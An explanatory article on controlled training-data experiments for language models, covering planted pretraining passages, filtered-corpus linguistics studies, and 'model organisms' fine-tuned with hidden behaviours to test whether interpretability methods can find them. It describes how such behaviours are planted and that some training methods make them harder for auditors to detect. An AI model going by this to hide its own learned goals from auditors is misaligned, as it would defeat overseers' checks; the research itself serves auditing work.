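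Random planting also helps researchers check whether a method can detect training data. An earlier benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before and after developers collected a model's training text. A method could do well on it by recognising the dates and topics of newer articles, without detecting whether the model had trained on them. In Hubble, planted and unplanted passages differ only by chance. When a book passage had appeared once in 500 billion tokens, a standard method ranked it above an unplanted passage 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The method always ranked the planted passage higher when it had appeared 256 times.

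To test for interference, Wei and colleagues trained three more models with 1 billion parameters, each with planted data from only one area (copyright, privacy or test questions). The results matched those of the model with all the planted data. This is stronger evidence than a 100-step test because the models completed their training, but it covers only interference between areas, so there could still be interference within an area.

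Hubble controls how often a passage appears and when, but only for passages the researchers chose in advance to plant. The rest of the corpus is ordinary web text, so the design can't show which documents the model learned everything else from. The whole project took 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, far more computation than Bordt and Pawelczyk's run.

### Training only on invented text

A researcher gains the most control by writing all the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, trained models from scratch on fictional biographies. Such studies can measure exactly what a model has memorised, according to Wei and colleagues, but they need several training runs and use small models that differ greatly from commercial ones.

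One of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments gives an idea of how well these results carry over to models also trained on web text. Allen-Zhu, Li and two colleagues had trained GPT-2 models only on computer-generated mathematics problems. Bordt and Pawelczyk added 500,000 problems of the same kind, with solutions of at most ten steps, to the ordinary web text in their training data. Guessing would give the right answer 4.3% of the time.

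| Steps in the solution | Accuracy with the problems in training | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

The main finding from the GPT-2 models carried over to the new model, which also did slightly better on problems longer than any in its training data. It was less accurate than the GPT-2 models, which is not surprising, since the problems made up only 0.09% of its training text.

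The data probes that Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues propose go further. Unlike the probes that read a model's activations, these are sequences of tokens that a known random process generates. A simple case is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and each repeats with probability 0.9. Starting from A, the probability that the next three tokens are A, A, B is exactly 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The unpredictability of the text, called its entropy rate, is

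−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits per token.

If each token repeated with probability 0.5 instead, the rate would be 1 bit. Unlike with scraped text, a researcher can change this number while keeping the tokens and their overall frequencies the same, generate as much new test text as needed, and calculate how probable a trained model's output is under the original process.

However, these sequences have no topics, grammar or facts. In their one example, the researchers trained a model with GPT-2 small's design on a Markov chain and varied the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random. They compared the trend with ordinary GPT-2's output only qualitatively. Their rule is to apply a finding to real models only if a matched test on those models shows an effect in the same direction. So far, the proposal is mainly a plan for future research.

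### Removing a pattern from the text

Linguists often remove text instead of adding it, as Sindlinger and colleagues did to test influence functions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls the method filtered corpus training and says its main purpose is to test whether a model can extend a rule to cases absent from its training data.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied it to phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words and 11.5 million utterances. They trained one set of models on the full corpus and another on the corpus without these phrases.

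Removing sentences has side effects that could confound the result. It shortens the corpus, so the researchers repeated other sentences until both sets of models read the same number of tokens. It also changes how common individual words are, so they scored each phrase C as

score = (1 / |C|) · log(p(C | earlier words) / u(C))

where |C| is the length of the phrase, p is the model's probability for it and u is the probability based only on how common each token is in that corpus. Dividing by u prevents a phrase from scoring well just because its words are frequent.

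A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase higher than all four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random scoring would pass 6.25% of the time. The models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and those trained without any of the phrases the search had found still passed 47%.

The search could have missed a few phrases, although it found 17 of 18 in a sample checked by hand. To see whether a few examples could teach a pattern, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the phrases with scrambled versions in another corpus, but their conclusions stayed the same. Models that saw only phrases with the order "ninety whopping a pages" passed 37% of the tests for that order and 43% for the normal order, which they had never seen. Something in the rest of English must have favoured the normal order.

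One likely source is phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat several days as a single unit. When the researchers removed these phrases as well, unseen examples of "a beautiful five days" became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of other text had little effect. The model had therefore learned part of the pattern from sentences that do not contain it, which counting only exact examples in the training text would have missed.

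Researchers can try to avoid the problem by choosing patterns with few close relatives, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. Their first filters for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore" relied on automatic grammatical analysis and missed many examples, so they instead removed every sentence that contained any of these words. This catches more examples but also removes sentences unrelated to the rule.

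Removing more related constructions changes the training data more, which makes the results harder to interpret. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested models on sentences with "let alone", as in "He can't walk, let alone run". From one version of the corpus, the researchers removed 2,312 sentences containing "let alone", "much less", "never mind" or "not to mention". From another, they also removed comparisons such as "more than", which linguists think are related in meaning. The models had learned some of the grammar of "let alone", but even those trained on the full corpus showed no sign of having learned that the second item should be the more demanding one. Filtering could therefore help explain where the grammar came from, but not the meaning, which the models had apparently not learned.

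## Models with planted behaviours as test cases

Bordt and Pawelczyk knew what to look for in their model because they had added it to the training text. With a commercial model, nobody has a full list of what it learned. If a method seems to reveal a hidden preference in such a model, researchers can't check the result against a known answer or count what the method missed. They therefore train a known behaviour into a model and test whether the method can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species.

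### How researchers plant a behaviour

Researchers make most model organisms by taking a finished chat model and training it a little more (fine-tuning it) on a small dataset about the intended behaviour. Suppose they want the model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The dataset could contain conversations in which the assistant recommends 450°F. It could also contain synthetic documents, such as articles and advertisements written by a language model, in which 450°F is common knowledge.

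Interpretability methods have worked well on models with planted behaviours. Researchers have used these methods to recover the secret word from models trained to give hints about a word without revealing it. In another test, teams found the hidden goal of a model organism with the help of a sparse autoencoder.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, suspected that these tests were too easy. If every document in the dataset is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making baking-related words more likely in any context. This bias might then appear in its activations on unrelated text.

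To look for it, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated, for each of the first five positions,

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where h′ⱼ and hⱼ are the middle-layer residual streams of the fine-tuned and the original model at position j. They interpreted δ in two main ways:

- They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat tokens, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments".
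- They added a multiple of it to the residual stream while the fine-tuned model was writing, which is called steering. One model had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

The study covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It used GPT-5 to try to identify what each had learned, and another model to grade the answers from 1 to 5. An answer usually needed only the general topic to get a 2, but it needed details to get a 4.

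| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The traces, and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| The traces only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, but no traces | 39% | 1% |

The traces were about as useful when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training, even though the difference then also included the effects of that training. Chat training uses varied data and left little or no trace of its own.

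To test whether the lean is a form of overfitting, Minder and colleagues removed it. They replaced the part of each activation that lies along δ with the original model's value:

h″ = h′ − P h′ + P h, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

If δ points along the first axis, with h′ = (5, 2) and h = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). All three models tested this way became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfitted. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at this, but the same happened when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

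The traces weakened when the researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a set of false facts. Adding just 4,000 samples made a large difference, and with 40,000 samples GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2. But training on the mixture also instilled the false facts less strongly, especially in the model based on Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have faded partly because the behaviour itself was weaker.

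### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to keep the strength of a behaviour constant while changing how a model acquired it. They chose three harmless behaviours:

- believing eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the butter should come straight from the freezer
- favouring Italian dishes when the conversation is about food
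- mentioning submarines when the conversation is about the military

The researchers planted each behaviour by fine-tuning on conversations, on synthetic documents, or on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six methods in total.

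The seventh method, which Szablewski and colleagues call integrated DPO, has no separate fine-tuning stage. The developers of OLMo 2 1B used DPO late in its training and published the data. Szablewski and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before that stage and repeated the stage with a small part of the data changed. They rewrote existing answers for Italian food, added pairs from other datasets for submarines, and generated new pairs for cakes. They aimed to approximate what the original data would have looked like if it had favoured the behaviour from the start.

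According to the researchers' summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the changed pairs always made up less than 2.5% of the data. In one set of Italian-food models, the integrated run used about 378,000 examples, while separate fine-tuning produced the behaviour at a similar strength with 80 to 2,816 examples.

Combining three behaviours, seven methods and two base models (OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B) gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and 5 repeat submarine models with different data, bringing the total to 61.

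### Matching the strength

A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to catch than one that mentions them only occasionally. The researchers therefore measured how often each model showed its behaviour on prompts meant to trigger it, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until the rates were similar across the seven versions. The OLMo models gave false cake facts in 23% to 31% of answers about cakes, favoured Italian dishes in 9% to 15% of answers about food, and mentioned submarines in 73% to 81% of answers about the military.

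Nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. That difference is small for submarines but large for Italian food, where the share of answers showing the preference ranged from 9.2% to 14.5% across versions.

The behaviours rarely appeared where they should not, with an average rate of 0.14% on general prompts. The researchers also gave ordinary outputs from each model to another language model without telling it what the behaviour was. It usually failed to identify the behaviour, but it did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents. Because the behaviour in those models could be identified without access to activations, the researchers left them and their Gemma counterparts out of the main results.

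### How the study scored each method

All four methods in the main comparison started from differences in activations between the model organism and an earlier checkpoint. For OLMo, that checkpoint came before the DPO stage, so for every version, integrated or not, the differences included a full round of DPO.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. A researcher inserts the activations into the oracle's own residual stream and asks, for example, what information they contain. In earlier work, oracles had recovered secret words from model organisms. Szablewski and colleagues made the task harder by using only general questions and 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviours:

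1. The oracle produced 50 descriptions for each prompt.
2. Gemini 3 Flash read the descriptions for five prompts, 250 in all, and guessed what fine-tuning had changed. It made 240 guesses per model across two layers.
3. Two judges who knew the answer marked each guess. Both were also Gemini 3 Flash, one checking only the topic and the other the details.
4. The score was the share of favourable verdicts at the better layer.

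For steering, a language model compared steered and unsteered answers to 20 unrelated prompts and guessed the behaviour, and a judge graded the guess from 1 to 5. For the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which turn activations into predicted tokens, a judge who knew the behaviour marked which of the top 100 tokens were relevant. The score was the total probability of those tokens, averaged over 35 positions. This test is easier than the other two because nothing had to be guessed, whereas an auditor would have to notice the relevant tokens without knowing what to look for.

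Reporting results from the best layer also raises every method's score. Steering worked better at the middle layer for the Italian food behaviour and at later layers for the submarine behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has no score to use in choosing a layer.

### Results by training method

The logit lens shows how much the training method can matter. These are the probabilities it gave to relevant tokens in the OLMo models, at the best of three layers:

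| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, alone | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, alone | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Synthetic documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | Left out |
| Synthetic documents, alone | 2.4% | 0.04% | Left out |

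With the logit lens, the submarine model trained only on conversations scored 20 times as high as the integrated one, although the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often (80.5% of answers versus 75.2%). A benchmark with only the conversation-trained model would make the logit lens look excellent.

The methods rank differently for different behaviours. Synthetic documents made the cake facts easiest to find but left almost no sign of Italian food. The integrated model scored highest for Italian food, against the general pattern, but this result may be noise. It comes from the middle layer, where the researchers say the Italian-food scores did not exceed their noise estimate. They made this estimate by having the judge for one behaviour score models with a different behaviour.

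Activation oracles and steering gave more consistent results for integrated DPO. In the first version of the study, which had 54 models, the integrated model had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour on both measures. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that integrated training often, but not always, makes a behaviour harder to find.

Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy less reliably than the earlier study had suggested. Accuracy fell in four comparisons and rose in two, even though half the training data was unrelated. This may be because the researchers had matched the strength of the behaviours, whereas in the experiments of Minder and colleagues mixing had also weakened them. The datasets also differed in size and content, so the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

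The source of the training data also mattered. The researchers retrained five of the submarine models on computer-generated examples and matched their strength to that of the originals. The behaviour became harder to find whichever training method was used, though by widely varying amounts. The researchers don't know which property of the data was responsible. Changing the base model from OLMo to Gemma left the order of the training methods similar in two of four comparisons and changed it substantially in the other two.

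Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain these results. When the researchers retrained the seven OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores changed little compared with the differences between methods. However, the cake facts were hard to detect with most methods in any version, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The submarine models showed much larger differences and would have been a better test, but the researchers lacked the computing resources to retrain them.

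### Without an earlier checkpoint

All these scores depend on having an earlier checkpoint to compare with. When the researchers applied the logit lens directly to the submarine model's activations, instead of to the difference, the figure fell from 68.7% to 0.0012%. Outsiders often have no earlier checkpoint. Developers normally keep some, but these may already have the behaviour if the model learned it early in training.

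Sparse autoencoders did poorly even with an earlier checkpoint for comparison. The researchers used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,384 features on twelve Gemma models, and measured what share of the most changed features had a relevant label. On general prompts, the share exceeded the noise estimate for only one model (6.2% against 5.7%). On prompts about the military, it did so for all five submarine models, but choosing such prompts requires already suspecting the topic. A larger dictionary or better labels might improve the results.

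### Learning the behaviour from another model

The study's 96 further models learned a behaviour from another model's answers, a process called distillation. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the one that trains on them is the student:

1. A teacher with the behaviour answered prompts on the relevant topic, such as food.
2. A student without the behaviour trained on these answers, either alone or mixed with the teacher's answers to general prompts.
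3. The researchers chose a point in training at which the student showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher.

OLMo teachers had Gemma students and vice versa. If a teacher and its student had started from the same model, the student might have picked up the teacher's preferences even from unrelated text, as the cat-loving model picked up its preference from numbers.

The behaviour was generally far harder to find in students than in models that had learned it directly. This may be partly because the researchers kept all the teacher's answers, including those that didn't show the behaviour. An OLMo teacher that favoured Italian food in 11.5% of its answers would give its student almost eight answers without the preference for each one with it. This explanation is weaker for submarines, which appeared in about three-quarters of the answers.

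Some teachers were never trained on the behaviour and were only prompted to show it. Activation oracles were especially accurate on these teachers and also did well on their students, so distillation does not always hide a behaviour. But these teachers showed the behaviour on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, and some of their students were easy to identify from their ordinary answers. The oracles may therefore have succeeded because the behaviour was noticeable in the models' answers.

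### Control and realism

When researchers control the training data, they have a known answer to score interpretability methods against. The easiest way to get that control is to train on a small dataset about one subject, but this also leaves the clearest traces. Integrated DPO is more realistic but less convenient. Each run took about four hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, while fine-tuning a finished model took about half an hour on a single A100.

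Even the integrated models may not resemble a model that picked up a behaviour by accident. Someone still chose the behaviour and wrote or selected examples of it, and the changes affected only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect a behaviour to be harder to find the earlier a model learns it, but they did not test this. One way to test it would be to plant behaviours during pretraining, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did. It is hard to measure how realistic any model organism is, because that would require a naturally learned behaviour that researchers already know.

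The base models have about a billion parameters, which the researchers think is probably too few for more sophisticated behaviours. None of the three behaviours involves deception or a hidden goal. A larger model that deceives its users might be easier to audit because deception affects more of what it does, or harder because it represents the behaviour in a more complicated way. Three behaviours are too few to show why one is easier to find than another. The submarine models were the easiest to read with the logit lens, but they also showed their behaviour most often, and the researchers never varied the strength of a single behaviour.

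The matching is also imperfect, because two models can favour Italian food equally often but in different ways. For example, one might recommend pasta every time while the other praises a wide range of dishes. The researchers suspect that such differences remain and may explain some of the results.

### The case for continuing to use them

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that, to avoid fooling themselves, researchers need tasks with empirical feedback, such as finding a model organism's hidden goal. Without such tasks, they would have to judge a method by whether its explanations sound plausible, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even a random direction in BERT can show a plausible pattern.

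An easy test is also much more informative when a method fails it than when it passes. If a method can't find a fondness for submarines in a small model, even with an earlier checkpoint for comparison, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing wrong with a commercial model.

Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about model organisms with more realistic constraints, and advise mixing as much unrelated data into training as possible without losing the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include many versions of each behaviour, made by different training methods and from different base models, and report how strongly each version shows it. AuditBench, another 2026 benchmark, includes several versions of each behaviour but does not explicitly match their strength. If the versions are matched in strength, a researcher can average a method's scores over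 all of them, so that one unusually easy model doesn't decide the result.
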